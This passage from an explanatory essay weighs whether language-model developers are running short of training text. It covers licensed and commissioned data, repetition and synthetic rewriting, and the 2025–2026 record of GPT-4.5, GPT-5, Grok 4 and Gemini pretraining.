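A developer reaches its price limit when more text is for sale and would improve the model, but costs more than the improvement is worth. The ten million typists are an example. A start-up with $50 million reaches this limit long before a company with $50 billion, and either could afford more text if chips became cheaper or customers paid more for small improvements.

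The Epoch AI forecast estimates when cheap fresh text will run out. It can't show when the other two events will happen, because it includes no prices and no measure of how good the resulting models are.

### The best case for a hard limit

Those who expect a hard limit can accept that more text exists but still argue that money won't produce enough of it. Tramel estimates that licensed publishers, including those of news, books and academic work, could supply 0.1 to 1 trillion tokens, and forums 1 to 2 trillion. Buying all of it would add at most 3 trillion tokens to the public web's 100 trillion, which is a central estimate. If computation grows fourfold a year and the ratio of tokens to parameters stays the same, the largest run will need twice as much text each year, and the licensed text would cover about two weeks of that growth.

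The larger reserves are harder to obtain. Privacy concerns and rival owners make it difficult for a developer to use text from closed platforms and messaging apps, and Villalobos and colleagues think social media posts are considerably lower in quality than web pages. They also judge that the existing stocks of images and video are too small to prevent a bottleneck. Commissioned writing could in theory cover the first doubling, since ten million people would produce 88 trillion tokens in a year, but the next doubling would need more than twice as many people.

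The remaining options, repetition and rewriting, both use text the developer already has. Repeats become less useful, and Tramel reports that after about two passes, practitioners see more harm in models that use only some of their parameters at a time than in dense ones. For a capable model, many rewrites may also have the same effect as further repeats. On this view, a laboratory that has used the public web can postpone the limit a few times through clever processing, but every method works on the same information and eventually stops helping.

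This argument is strong for fresh human text, because even a hundredfold rise in price would bring out little more of it within a year or two. It is weaker as a case that progress will end, because it holds only if developers have no other use for their computation. They can train models for longer on tasks with checkable answers, which require problems more than prose, and they can look for methods that learn more from each page. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that better techniques cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 2.5 each year, partly through better use of data. If even half of that gain, measured in orders of magnitude, came from needing less text, it would offset a large part of the yearly growth in demand for text.

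### What happened to pretraining in 2025 and 2026

The record of the last two years fits both views. In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large pretrained model that many people found disappointing. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI believes OpenAI itself thought it was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. Earlier generations had each used roughly a hundred times as much computation as the one before, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released that summer, used less computation for pretraining than GPT-4.5.

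OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models, called reasoning training. A pretrained model attempts problems in mathematics, programming and other subjects, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful approaches more likely. For a time, this gave gains comparable to those of a much larger pretraining run at a small fraction of the cost. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, wrote that pretraining "isn't dead" and was only on hold until the returns on reasoning training fell to the same level.

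Transformer explains the pause mainly by a shortage of chips. Training GPT-5 on the old trend would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP. By You's estimate, OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and would have had to use about half of them for three months, when it also needed them to serve customers and run experiments. He did not expect a run of that size before 2027. Rohan Pandey, another former OpenAI researcher, similarly asked people to wait for the new data centres before declaring pretraining over.

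xAI did spend heavily on pretraining. Its Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model, Transformer reports, without being clearly better than GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University blames weaker algorithms. The example shows that more data doesn't guarantee a better model, though it can't show what the same data would have done in another laboratory's hands.

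At Google, by contrast, Vinyals disputed the belief that scaling was over. He wrote "No walls in sight!" and said the improvement from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3.0 was as big as any the team had seen. As a leader of the project, he had reason to sound confident, and he did not say how much of the improvement came from additional text.

By 2026, people close to model development were saying that pretraining was changing more than ending. In his February lecture, Tramel, who works on synthetic data at Nvidia, said that training on web text alone was "hitting limits" and that developers now built the leading models with synthetic pretraining. Depue wrote in July that laboratories were entering a period in which data would limit them more than computation. He credited visible progress over the previous year, including OpenAI's in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity, largely to purpose-made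 tasks and carefully collected text. He also warned that reasoning training was itself running short of hard problems.

Text may have been scarce despite all this progress. Developers short of text would have responded in many of the same ways as developers short of chips, by training smaller models, moving their effort to reasoning and improving their algorithms. Models would have improved in either case.

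The run that OpenAI didn't attempt shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations. With 10²⁷ FLOP, a run at 20 tokens per parameter needs 58 trillion tokens, which is within the central estimate of usable public text. At 240 tokens per parameter, which may suit a very sparse model, it needs 200 trillion, twice that estimate. A lack of chips may have prevented the run before a lack of text could. If so, neither the pause nor the success of later models is evidence that there was enough text for it.

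Heavy use of synthetic text doesn't prove that a developer is short of natural text. Roberts and colleagues found that the best mixture included 32% rewrites even when natural text was unlimited, so a developer with plenty of web pages would use them too. Growing data budgets are just as ambiguous when most of the money goes to expert-made tasks. Better evidence would be how many passes the largest runs now make over their best web text, and whether another trillion good tokens would noticeably improve the result. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could answer both questions, but they have not published the figures.
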